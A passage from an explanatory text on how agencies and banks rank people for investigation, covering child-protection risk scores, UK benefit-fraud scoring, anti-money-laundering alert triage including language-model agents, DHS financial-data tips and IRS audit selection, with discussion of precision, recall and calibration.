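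Nash objected to AURA because so many false positives could overwhelm the agency and because SAS kept the formula secret. The first objection is about the length of the list, which the county could have shortened. The secrecy was harder to fix. A good result on old reports also might not have been repeated on new ones.

Cohen objects to the term "false positive", because some of the 3,829 children may have suffered less severe abuse. That is quite possible, but SAS tested AURA against deaths and severe injuries, so we can't tell from the result how many such children there were. Her other argument is stronger. She wanted a high score to lead to an extra review or a second caseworker, and a precision of 4 per cent may be good enough for that, though it would not justify taking children from their parents. If each extra review took two hours, 4,000 of them would take five people about a year.

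The county's caseworkers already assessed risk with a questionnaire called Structured Decision Making (SDM), which sorts families into four risk classes. Nash reported on children who had died or suffered a critical incident after investigations between 2012 and 2016. SDM had put 565 of them in the two highest classes and 366 in the two lowest, a recall of about 61 per cent. This is lower than AURA's 76 per cent, but recall alone does not show which tool is better, because a tool that rated every family high would have a recall of 100 per cent. Nash's figures cover only cases that ended badly, so they do not show how many other families SDM rated high.

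### A later score in Los Angeles

DCFS, the county's child-protection department, dropped AURA and in 2021 introduced a different score, which predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of an investigation. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by the model's developers (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026), reports that in tests 56.9 per cent of children in the top-scoring tenth entered care within that time, making up 40.8 per cent of all the children who did. Compared with an AURA list covering the same share of cases, precision (the share of flagged cases in which the predicted outcome occurred) was 13 times as high, but lift (precision divided by the outcome's rate across all cases) was only about half as high.

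Most of this difference comes from the outcome each model predicts. About 13 per cent of the investigated children entered foster care, while about one in 180 referrals in the AURA test was followed by a death or severe injury. Foster care is also the authorities' decision, so the model that predicts it is partly predicting what officials will do.

The developers also report an "area under the curve" of 0.83, which means that a randomly chosen child who entered care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not 83 per cent of the time. They wrongly interpret it as 83 per cent of cases classified correctly. The measure doesn't depend on any cut-off, so it can't be used to work out how many families on a particular list have the problem.

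DCFS gives closer supervision to investigations in the top tenth that involve a child aged ten or younger. The developers cite an evaluation that found 23 per cent fewer deaths and near-deaths after such investigations in the first three offices to take part than in other offices. The result is encouraging, though the offices may have differed in other ways. DCFS added the last of its regional offices in June 2026.

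In three offices, the agency also uses software to flag some investigations in the bottom half of the ranking that staff might safely close early. Between July and December 2025, it flagged 378 out of 2,005 investigations. Staff in all three offices said the flag sometimes appeared on neglect reports that clearly needed investigating, typically because the family had little history in the records, which can lower its score.

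### Ranks and probabilities

A person's rank depends on how everyone else scores. In the newer Los Angeles system, a score of 10 means a case is in the top tenth. If every family in the county became safer, a tenth of the cases would still score 10. Similarly, if all 20,000 errors in the invented example disappeared, the agency would still have 10,000 people at the top of its ranking, and its staff could spend the whole year investigating them.

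A score can also look like a probability without being one. A score is calibrated if the problem occurs as often as the score implies, so about 30 in 100 people with a score of 30 per cent have the problem. An agency can check this by grouping people by score and counting the outcomes in each group. A 2014 study by SDM's developers, which Nash summarized, did something similar for risk classes, following families in California for 18 months.

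| SDM risk class | New investigation | Confirmed maltreatment | Child removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

The risk classes are in the right order for every outcome. But about seven in eight families classed as "very high risk" kept their children at home, which a reader might not guess from the label.

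An agency that has counted outcomes this way can attach the observed rates to its scores. The ranking stays in the same order, so a list of the top 10,000 would contain the same people. The rates matter more when the agency uses a fixed cut-off or multiplies the score by a sum of money, and when caseworkers see the number.

Caseworkers at Illinois's child-protection department saw scores from a program called Rapid Safety Feedback, which rated the risk that children reported to the department's hotline would be killed or severely injured within two years. The Chicago Tribune obtained the internal data in 2017, and Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017) reproduces part of the Tribune's report. More than 4,100 children had a rating of 90 per cent or higher, including 369 rated at 100 per cent, and the alerts overwhelmed caseworkers.

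If the ratings had been calibrated, at least 3,690 of those 4,100 children would have died or been severely injured within two years. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* reports 2.16 deaths from maltreatment per 100,000 children in Illinois in 2016, or roughly 60 deaths among the state's nearly three million children. Severe injuries are more common than deaths, but thousands of the 4,100 children would have had to suffer them for the ratings to be calibrated.

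The program's maker, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects, replied that the scores measured how closely a case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and did not predict those outcomes. It agreed that the wording on the state's portal was confusing and said it had corrected the wording. It also blamed errors in the state's data and pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3 per cent of the cases it had analyzed.

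A child can closely match the profile of children who died and still have a low probability of dying. Suppose nine in ten children who died had been reported before and lived with an adult who used drugs. If 10,000 children fit that description and 20 of them die within two years, the risk for each child is 0.2 per cent, not 90. Eckerd's explanation is statistically reasonable, but a caseworker who sees "100 per cent" next to a child's name will probably read it as a prediction.

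The department ended the $366,000 program that December. The department's director, Beverly Walker, said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool* names two children under age two who died without a high-risk rating.

Those deaths show that recall was below 100 per cent, as it would be for almost any short list, but not whether the ranking was worse than the alternatives. To find that out, the department would have had to count how many of the 4,100 children came to serious harm and compare that with the number on an equally long list chosen another way, such as the youngest children with an earlier report. Eckerd's reply gives no such count. If 5 per cent of the children had come to harm, the percentages on the screen would have been badly wrong, but the list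 might still have been far better than a random one.

### A precision of one-third in the UK

DWP tested its housing-benefit score in a 2019 pilot in which 16 councils reviewed claims. The reviews changed the benefit in 64 per cent of high-risk cases and 22 per cent of medium-risk ones. DWP concluded that the model was a good predictor and extended it nationwide.

The civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch later obtained DWP's figures for the first three years, and the Guardian reported them in June 2024. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), only about one in three people reviewed was receiving the wrong amount. The other two-thirds, about 200,000 people, had legitimate claims, which implies around 300,000 reviews.

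Precision had fallen to about half of what was expected from the pilot. The pandemic may be one reason, since DWP noted that claimants were having fewer of the changes in circumstances that usually reduce an award. The design of the list may be another. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2021) told councils that the model did not account for recent reviews, so a claim could keep its high score after a council had checked it. Councils could skip such claims if they noticed them.

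The same guidance describes the score as the probability of a change in entitlement, but also says that large awards help push supported-housing claims up the ranking. If the score rises with the size of the award, it is more like an expected amount than a probability.

Even the one-third figure may be too high. DWP let councils count a review as successful if they ended a claim because the claimant had not answered requests for information. It also counted reviews that raised someone's benefit, which are useful corrections but not what most people would call fraud flags.

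Any method of selecting claims for review will include some correct ones. Big Brother Watch calls the £4.4 million spent on reviewing correct claims pointless, but judging that spending requires an estimate of how many correct claims another method would have included. The reviews found roughly 100,000 wrong claims. At the pilot's medium-risk rate of 22 per cent, finding the same number would have meant reviewing about 355,000 correct claims instead of 200,000. The medium-risk rate may also have fallen since the pilot, in which case this comparison understates what the score achieved.

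A simpler rule did better on a smaller group. In 2019, DWP funded reviews of self-employed claimants whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year, and 75 per cent of the reviews led to a change. But the rule covered only 72,000 claims and each review cost about £10 more, so it could not have replaced the whole list.

The most basic comparison would be with a random draw. DWP already checks random claims to estimate fraud and error. *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* covers about 12,900 of them. If DWP counted errors the same way in these checks and in the reviews prompted by its score, it could publish the score's lift. With a base rate of 2 per cent, a precision of one-third would be a lift of nearly 17. With a base rate of 30 per cent, the lift would be 1.1, and the model would be little better than random selection.

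An investigation is worthwhile if precision multiplied by the value of finding a real problem exceeds the cost of one investigation plus the burden on the person investigated. DWP paid £21.43 per review with a precision of one-third, or about £64 for each wrong claim it found. Many errors in a weekly rent payment will add up to more than that within a few months. But claimants have to gather documents, and Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* warns them that the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review within a month.

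Savings can also be higher than expected even when precision is lower than expected. Targeted Case Review, another DWP program, found errors in 20 per cent of the claims it examined in 2024–25, below the 24 per cent the department had expected. Its estimated savings over three years were still 11 per cent higher than expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

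DWP has since stopped requiring councils to follow the housing-benefit ranking. Under DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026), councils receive money to review all standard pension-age claims, apart from one small category, within the year. The department still sends them a monthly risk score for every claim, but councils can use local knowledge to choose the order of reviews. If a council is going to review a pensioner's claim anyway, the score can now affect only when that happens.

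## How banks rank customers and transactions for suspicion

Banks rank their customers because anti-money-laundering law makes them search on the state's behalf for people who disguise the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. The main US statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and most countries have similar laws. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* lists US banks' continuing duties as understanding their customer relationships, developing risk profiles, monitoring for suspicious transactions and keeping customer information up to date. Banks report their suspicions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit, which means it collects these reports and makes them available to investigators.

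### From a new account to a report

Suppose Tomas opens a business account for his used-car lot. The bank checks his identity and asks what he sells, how much cash he expects to handle and whether he will send money abroad. Software turns the answers into a customer risk rating, a score for the customer as a whole. The bank might add three points for a business that takes a lot of cash, two for transfers to a country with weak financial controls and one for a company less than a year old. All three apply to Tomas, so he gets six points and the bank classes him as high risk.

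The customer hasn't done anything suspicious yet, but his rating affects how often staff review his file and, at many banks, how easily his payments set off an alert.

The bank's transaction monitoring software then checks Tomas's payments against a set of rules. US banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, and splitting up a larger sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. A typical rule therefore flags repeated cash deposits just under $10,000. At Tomas's bank, three deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days trigger an alert if the customer is high risk, while a low-risk customer can make four without triggering one. Tomas is rated high risk, so when he deposits $9,400 one Friday, his third such deposit in eight days, he triggers an alert.

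A first-line analyst opens the alert and compares the deposits with what Tomas told the bank. Plenty of old cars sell for about $9,000, so she could close the alert. If she still has doubts, she passes it to an investigator, who opens a full case, reads through a year of transactions and perhaps asks Tomas for sales invoices. The investigator then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, which doesn't require proof of a crime. A US bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects the grounds for suspicion, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

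FinCEN stores the report in a database that police and other agencies can search. A detective may find Tomas's name there years later while investigating one of his buyers, or the report may go unread.

Tomas's bank chose most of the numbers in its rule, including the $8,000 and the ten days. A bank can test such numbers by having analysts examine a sample of activity just below the cut-off. If they find several cases worth reporting, the cut-off is probably too high. This resembles a random audit but covers only activity that nearly triggered the rule, so it can't reveal a laundering scheme that looks nothing like the pattern in the rule.

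The government sometimes sets the threshold for reporting a transaction. In March 2025, according to Reason (2025), FinCEN ordered money-service businesses in certain ZIP codes along the Texas and California borders to report any cash transaction over $200. Changing $250 into pesos in one of those ZIP codes then triggered an automatic report, while changing $9,000 in Chicago did not.

### What machine learning changes

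Rules like these produce far more alerts than reports, so some banks add a machine-learning model that scores the alerts. The model learns from past alerts, each labeled by whether it led to a report, and estimates how likely a new alert is to lead to one.

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 400 lead to reports, and the 5,000 alerts with the lowest scores include only eight of those 400. The bank can use the scores to order the alerts so that analysts review the most promising ones first. If they still review all 10,000, the scores affect only when each alert is reviewed. Alternatively, the bank can let the software close the bottom 5,000. This halves the analysts' work, but the bank files eight fewer reports a month, and the software rather than an analyst rules out those 5,000 alerts. An annual report might describe either use as "AI-assisted alert handling".

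A bank can also apply a model to all its transactions, including those that tripped no rule. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020) describes one that Jullum, Løland and colleagues built with data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. Developers often train such models on reported cases and ordinary payments, and leave out alerts that analysts investigated and dropped. Jullum and colleagues got better results when they included the dropped alerts, plausibly because those are the legitimate transactions that most resemble money laundering.

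### Why the labels are poor

After a bank files a suspicious activity report, it usually hears nothing more, whereas a tax agency that completes an audit has at least a finding about how much tax the person owed. The Bank Policy Institute (2018), which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of these reports.

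The other 96 per cent may still have been useful, since an agent can search FinCEN's database without telling the bank. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), and about 72 per cent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But a bank may never learn that its report helped to convict someone, so it can't correct its records.

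The model therefore learns to predict what analysts report. If analysts at Tomas's bank have reported most used-car dealers with cash deposits, the model will put him near the top of the queue, whether or not any of those dealers laundered money. An analyst who sees the high score may be more likely to report him, which would add another report of a used-car dealer to the training data. The labels are also selective, because the bank has none for payments that no rule or model flagged.

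Random audits would help banks much less than they help tax offices. If analysts reviewed a thousand randomly chosen payments, the bank would learn how many looked suspicious to an analyst, but not how many were criminal, because it can't search customers' homes or question their suppliers under oath.

A bank cannot measure its recall, the share of criminal accounts it detects, because it does not know which of its customers are criminals. Researchers can measure recall with simulated data. In Project Hertha (2025), the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England generated artificial data on 1.8 million bank accounts, so they knew which accounts were criminal. Banks that combined their own monitoring with analysis of the whole payment system found 12 per cent more illicit accounts than they did alone. This result may not carry over to real criminals, because the simulated ones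 behave the way the designers think criminals behave.

### How many alerts are false

The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one report for every 25 alerts. Vendors and consultants often claim that 90 or 95 per cent of bank alerts are false positives, usually without explaining whose alerts they counted or what they counted as false.

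The survey's totals seem to support a figure of 96 per cent, but this is not a false-positive rate. Several alerts can lead to a single report, so more than 4 per cent of alerts must have contributed to one. Analysts will also have closed some alerts on real launderers and reported many innocent people. The survey comes from a lobby group that wants lighter rules, although its totals are not implausible. The precision and recall of bank alerts are both unknown.

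FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, and the UK's financial intelligence unit received about 872,000 in the year to March 2024. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) estimated that authorities in the European Union investigated only about a tenth of the reports they received. The estimate is old, and countries count reports differently, but it suggests that investigators had far more reports than they could use.

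### Why banks report so much

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a one-in-200 chance that Tomas is laundering money. Filing a report costs the bank $100 in staff time. If Tomas is a launderer and the bank fails to report him, it loses $100,000 on average in fines and legal fees. Not reporting him therefore has an expected cost of $500, so the bank saves money by reporting a man it considers almost certainly innocent. Because the calculation leaves out any harm to Tomas, the bank should, on these figures, report anyone whose chance of guilt exceeds one in 1,000.

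In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that when banks respond to higher fines by reporting more weakly suspicious transactions, their reports become less useful to authorities deciding where to look. If a bank reported everybody, the authorities could not use its reports to pick out suspicious customers. Takáts concluded that lower fines could produce better information, and that governments could charge banks a fee for each report.

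In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said that the bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring over six years. This was a failure of the whole system, far more serious than one analyst misjudging a customer. The risk of a fine for a single missed case is probably much smaller than compliance staff fear, but they are unlikely to get into trouble for filing an unnecessary report.

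### Account closures

The bank may also decide that Tomas costs too much to keep. If it earns $200 a year from his account and spends $500 reviewing his alerts, closing the account saves money even if every alert turns out to be false. Banks call dropping or refusing whole categories of customers in this way "de-risking". A customer can therefore lose his account because of his risk rating without anyone concluding that he did something wrong.

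GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018) estimated from a survey that between 2014 and 2016, 80 per cent of banks along the US southwest border closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), by the Charity & Security Network, an association of charities that work abroad, found that two-thirds of such charities had experienced banking problems, mostly delayed transfers, and about 6 per cent had lost an account. In the UK, banks closed about 45,000 accounts in 2016–17 and 343,000 in 2021–22, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator.

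These numbers show that closures are common but give little indication of how many were mistakes. Some of the British accounts surely belonged to fraudsters. The numbers also don't separate closures caused by the risk rating from those made for other reasons, such as low profits. Banks don't generally record customers' religion or ethnicity, so surveys and complaints provide most of the evidence that particular minorities lose accounts more often.

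On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed letting US banks ask about the immigration status and work authorization of people who own or control a company that banks with them. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) traces the idea to an executive order that linked unlawful immigration to financial crime. Banks could ask when "risk indicators or supervisory concerns" warranted it. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) notes that the proposal defines neither term and doesn't address anti-discrimination law, so banks that ask could face discrimination claims. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

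If FinCEN adopts the rule, a bank could ask every foreign-born owner about their immigration status, just to be safe. If it added the answers to its risk ratings, it would also monitor some customers more closely because of that status. FinCEN could reduce that danger by defining the risk indicators.

### What the customer finds out

A customer under suspicion would probably notice a delayed payment, a request for invoices or a letter closing the account, but wouldn't learn about a report. US law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction, and in the UK such "tipping off" can be a crime. The ban exists because a launderer who knew of the report could move the money.

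Secrecy also keeps innocent people from correcting mistakes. If the bank mistook Tomas's sale of 12 cars for structuring, he could show it the 12 invoices, but only if someone asks for them. Staff who worry about tipping off may refuse to explain a closure even when the bank hasn't filed a report. A customer who gets no reason can't tell whether the bank suspects him of a crime or just finds his account unprofitable.

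UK banks must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account opened since 28 April 2026, and explain why they are closing it. The rules have exceptions for suspected crime, so customers flagged by monitoring may benefit least.

### What supervisors now expect

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs. The proposal replaced one from July 2024 and carries out parts of a 2020 law (DLA Piper, 2026). FinCEN (2026) says banks could direct more of their resources toward higher-risk areas. Once a bank had properly established its program, regulators could bring certain supervisory or enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. FinCEN also accepts that a program can be effective without detecting every illicit transaction, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026).

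The proposal also encourages automation. As quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it would count in a bank's favor to do useful analysis with "artificial intelligence, federated learning, or other advanced monitoring tools". (Federated learning lets several banks train a shared model without pooling their customer data.) Three other banking regulators proposed matching rules, but Mondaq reports that the Federal Reserve did not join them. American Banker's seminar announcement *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) shows that banks were still waiting for a final rule in September 2026. Under FinCEN's proposal, the rule would take effect 12 months after it becomes final.

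If missing a single case is less risky for banks, they have less reason to report people like Tomas. Takáts hoped lower fines would have this effect. But regulators might find it harder to act against a bank whose model closes the wrong alerts. That would depend largely on whether they treated a bad model as a fault in how the bank set up its program or in how it ran it, because the proposal protects the bank only from action over how it ran the program.

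In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators also confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves time on thousands of routine cases, but it removes the analyst's reasons from the record. A developer would need those reasons to train a model on more than yes-or-no decisions, and an auditor would need them to check such a model.

In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from a faulty or misused model. It advised banks to have each model tested by people who did not build it. In 2021, regulators said that the guidance was not binding and that banks could decide how far to apply it to anti-money-laundering software. In October 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told small banks that it did not require them to validate their models every year. Annual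 tests may well be excessive for a small bank with a few simple rules, but an error in a model that closes alerts without anyone reading them could go unnoticed for a long time.

The European Union has gone further in requiring human involvement. Its anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lets banks use automated systems, including AI, to make decisions if the systems use only the data that banks collect for customer checks. A decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to change how closely the bank checks one, needs "meaningful human intervention". The customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a suspicious activity report.

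The list does not include closing an alert, so a European bank could probably let software dismiss half its alerts without breaching this provision, though other duties, such as effective monitoring, would still apply. The omission makes some sense because closing an alert rarely harms the customer. Wrongly dismissing one harms the launderer's victims, who have no right to challenge the decision.

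### Language models that triage alerts

Banks have begun to use language models for the work of first-line analysts. Some of these models are agents, which can carry out several steps using other software. In Tomas's case, an agent could collect his account history, search the news for his name, compare his deposits with local car prices and draft a note recommending that the alert be closed. The analyst would then read a one-page note instead of gathering the information from six systems.

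The gain in speed is plausible, since analysts spend much of their time gathering documents, but it is harder to know whether the recommendations are right. Most published results come from companies that sell the software, and they tend to measure how often the agent agrees with human analysts. An agent that agreed with analysts 98 per cent of the time would also reproduce their habit of reporting people who are almost certainly innocent.

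Software can also agree with analysts most of the time and still perform badly. At the hypothetical bank where 400 of 10,000 alerts end in reports, software that recommended closing every alert would agree with the analysts 96 per cent of the time. A bank would learn more by having experienced staff re-examine a sample of the closed alerts without seeing the agent's note, and by planting invented laundering cases among the real alerts to see how many the agent dismisses.

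An alert from a rule comes with a short reason that an analyst can check, such as three deposits in eight days. A language model's note is a fluent account of the customer, but it may omit an invoice that explains the flagged activity, and an analyst who reads only the note won't know the invoice exists.

### Financial data and traffic stops

Governments can also use financial records to choose people to stop or investigate, sometimes for purposes unrelated to money laundering. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* described the US Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which examine people's financial activity and pass tips to local police.

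The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* describes the case of Kyle Olson, whom a Montana officer pulled over, saying that his license plate was partly obstructed. A government document that Olson later received in his court case showed that a Border Patrol agent near Spokane had suggested the stop. The agent wrote of "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Police found cannabis products in the car. Olson was bringing them home to Wisconsin from his job at a licensed farm in California. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession.

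It is unclear whether software ranked Olson. The published passages describe an agent reviewing databases and don't mention a score. The document does not establish the claim by Techdirt, a technology blog, that the government puts bank records in bulk through an algorithm. US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, would not discuss its methods or data sources with 404 Media. The reporter Joseph Cox explained in WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that the agency also declined to say whether it gets warrants for the data.

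The interviewer suggested to Cox that the method had worked, since the police did catch someone. Cox called that a fair criticism and pointed to a Texas driver whom police had stopped and searched because of the same kind of prediction, though the driver had done nothing wrong. Two cases can't show how often the tips are right. We would need a count of all the stops, including those in which police found nothing, and the Border Patrol has reasons to keep such figures secret. AP reported in 2025 that the agency had tried to keep its license-plate readers out of court documents, and had even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them.

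The source of the financial data is also unknown. The privacy group EPIC argues in *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency's silence raises concerns about whether it obtained the records lawfully. Suspicious activity reports are one possible source, though no published evidence shows that the teams used them.

The Transaction Record Analysis Center in Arizona keeps a database of money transfers, which held 145 million records in 2021 and was open to officers from hundreds of agencies, according to the ACLU of Florida. Officials usually justify it as a tool against money laundering and trafficking, but The Intercept (2025) found court records in which immigration officers used transfer data to track down a Mexican man whose only charge was returning to the country after deportation. Arizona's attorney general later said that deportation officers had lost access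 in June 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Customers who send money home through money transfer companies often have no bank account, so they can't easily avoid the database.

### Bank checks on UK benefit claimants

The UK has given a benefit agency a legal route to bank data, with published limits. Under a 2025 act, DWP can send a bank an Eligibility Verification Notice, which orders it to search its own records for accounts that receive certain benefits and meet set criteria. The benefits are Universal Credit, the main payment for working-age people on low incomes, Pension Credit, and Employment and Support Allowance. DWP issued the first notice on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?*

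One criterion could be savings above £16,000, the limit for Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), the bank would check every account that receives Universal Credit, add the balances of the same person's other accounts at that bank, and report the cases over the limit to DWP. It would send the holder's name, date of birth, account details and how the account met the criterion. DWP may not ask for transaction information or give the bank a list of claimants to look up.

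This yes-or-no rule flags everyone above the limit, whether by £1 or £100,000, without ranking them. DWP still has to choose a cut-off, which the code allows it to set above £16,000. A cut-off of £20,000 would avoid flagging people who had briefly gone over the limit, but miss some who should not be receiving the benefit. The code describes an initial "Test and Learn" period with a few banks, in which DWP may refine the criteria to reduce false positives and will check whether it has enough staff to deal with the results.

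The search could produce false positives. Suppose Denise receives Universal Credit and holds £18,000 in trust for her nephew. The money doesn't count as hers, but the bank sees only a balance over the limit. Sullivan, of the charity Child Poverty Action Group, notes in *Benefits and banks* that the code does not mention money held in trust. She also expects the search to flag landlords who receive rent directly from the benefit system. DWP says it will destroy data on people who turn out not to be claimants.

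DWP says in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing and that it can't decide anyone's entitlement on this information alone. It expects to save £1.2 billion by 2030–31. DWP estimates that undeclared savings and long stays abroad cost £1.5 billion in Universal Credit and Pension Credit in 2025–26 alone. If losses continued at that rate, the expected savings would be less than a fifth of them. That is modest for a search of so many accounts, though the slow start with a few banks may partly explain it.

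Denise's protection depends mostly on what happens after the bank flags her account. DWP must consider the other information it holds before suspending her payments, but Sullivan notes that the act does not require it to ask her first. She can't appeal a suspension, but she can ask for payments to resume because of hardship, or apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the department acted lawfully. If DWP decides no action is needed, it may never tell her that the bank flagged her account. An independent reviewer will assess how well the bank checks identify incorrect payments, but not the ordinary DWP procedures that determine whether Denise keeps her benefit.

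## How ranking changes investigators' work

Ranking changes how investigators find and check cases. Suppose Carla checks benefit claims in a small town. She used to find her own cases by following up tip-offs and reading claimants' files from the first page. Now headquarters sends her a ranked list of 40 names every Monday, with a note beside each name about what to check. She has to clear the list before the next one arrives, much as a bank analyst clears alerts.

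The change can affect Carla's work in four ways. She may finish more cases a week. She may investigate people she would never have picked herself. The notes may influence what she looks for in a file. Her manager, who can now count how many listed cases she closes, may start to judge her by that number. An agency that says its software only speeds up analysts is claiming that it has little effect on which cases they investigate, what they look for or how they are judged.

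FraudCaster, which the company Pondera sells to US benefit agencies, could plausibly affect all four. According to EPIC, the software scores applicants and recipients, sorts the alerts into tiers and shows investigators a dashboard with "investigation recommendations". One alert flags people on food assistance who travel 25 miles or more to shop. Carla might know that the town's only supermarket closed in the spring, but an investigator in another city would see only a suspicious journey. The results of closed cases feed back into the scoring, so how investigators close cases this month affects how later ones are ranked. Pondera presents the score as a way to prioritize enforcement, and EPIC notes that the company publishes no error rates.

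### How the IRS automated classification

The US tax agency's experience is better documented. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) covers models that the IRS uses or is testing for individuals, corporations and large partnerships.

For decades, classifiers read the individual returns with high DIF scores and decided which items deserved an audit, if any, and what kind of examiner should do it. IRS managers told TIGTA that different classifiers reached different results on the same pool of returns. The work also took examiners away from audits. A model now does this job in three steps:

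1. It calculates an expected amount for every line the taxpayer has filled in, using relationships between lines that it has learned from nearly all individual returns for that year.
2. It compares the expected amounts with the reported ones and gives a higher risk score to lines with larger differences.
3. It passes the three highest-scoring issues to an examiner along with the return.

The examiner and their manager can drop any of the three issues or add others. DIF, rather than the model, still selects the returns, and DIF returns made up about 29 per cent of the field audits the division closed in fiscal 2023.

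The clearest gain is speed. The IRS moved 14 classifiers, the employees who review returns for audit potential, to audit work. Management estimated that this could add $26.1 million a year in tax assessments, or nearly $1.9 million per employee. The agency spent $7.9 million over about five years on contracts for the ranking model and a related one, so the project would pay for itself quickly if the estimate is right.

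But the estimate counts only the extra audits that the 14 can now do, so it would be the same even if the model chose issues badly. Suppose the audits that start from the model's issues raise $1 billion a year. If those issues were 3 per cent less productive than the ones classifiers would have picked, the IRS would lose $30 million and be worse off than before. If they were 3 per cent more productive, the gain would more than double. The quality of the issues could easily matter more than the time saved.

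The IRS had some reason to trust the model. It tested the model on historical data and then compared it with manual classification in a controlled pilot, which is a sound way to decide whether to replace people. TIGTA's published report does not give the results.

An agency can use the time that ranking saves to audit more returns or to employ fewer people. TIGTA warned that a hiring freeze, canceled funding and expected job cuts had made the IRS's plans uncertain. If the IRS loses more examiner hours to staff reductions than it saves through faster classification, it will audit fewer returns.

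### What three issues leave out

Suppose Victor, a wedding photographer, reports sales of $60,000 and travel costs of $14,000. The model predicts travel costs of about $5,000, so travel tops the list of items to check on his return, followed by his home office and a gift to charity. The examiner asks for tickets and hotel bills, which are all in order because Victor worked at a dozen weddings abroad. His reported sales fit the rest of the return, so they get a low score. But Victor says on his website that he photographs 40 weddings a year at $2,000 each, which would bring in $80,000.

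An examiner who starts from the whole return might look at the website and find the missing $20,000. One who starts from the list might never look there, although she is free to add sales as a fourth issue. A classifier could have made the same mistake, since $14,000 in travel costs would look odd to most people. The list gives every examiner a reasonable starting point, which is useful when classifiers disagree, but it becomes a problem if examiners check only the issues on it.

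The model also does not calculate how much tax a correction would bring in, so one of the three issues could be an odd-looking entry with very little money at stake.

TIGTA suggested that the IRS compare the issues the model lists with the ones examiners pursue. The comparison could show which issues should be removed, such as home office deductions if they never lead to an adjustment, and which are missing, such as unreported sales if examiners keep adding them and finding additional tax owed. The IRS already has the data, because examiners record each adjustment when they close a case.

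Audit results mostly arrive too late for the same year's model. For tax year 2021, the first audits could begin in October 2022, and the model finished its last run in February 2023, when few audits had closed. The IRS would have to use the results to improve later versions.

If examiners check little beyond the three named issues, the IRS will have few results for the others, and the model's choices will seem better than they are. This resembles the selective labels problem. The agency could give examiners a random tenth of returns without the list and compare what they find with the results from the other returns. This would also show how strongly the list influences examiners.

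### More money, but more audits that find nothing

TIGTA also looked at a separate model, then still in a pilot phase, that scores whole returns to choose which ones to audit. In tests, it yielded more tax per hour of audit work than the existing method, but a higher share of audits ended with no change to the return.

As the example of Ana and Ben shows, auditing people like Ben can raise more money even though more of the audits find nothing. The pilot result was awkward because the IRS had told Congress in February 2024 that its AI could reduce the number of audits that find nothing. Management had not decided whether to deploy the model.

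The no-change rate can also mislead a manager who checks it too soon. IRS management pointed out that audits that find nothing tend to close sooner than those that find something. Early results from any new method will therefore overstate the rate. A manager who judged the model after six months might drop it before the productive audits had closed.

Performance measures can also change how examiners behave. If Carla's manager counts closed cases, she has a reason to check only what the note mentions. If he counts the share of cases in which she finds an error, she may avoid complicated files. A numbered queue makes both measures easy to calculate, though a manager does not have to use either.

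### Corporations and large partnerships

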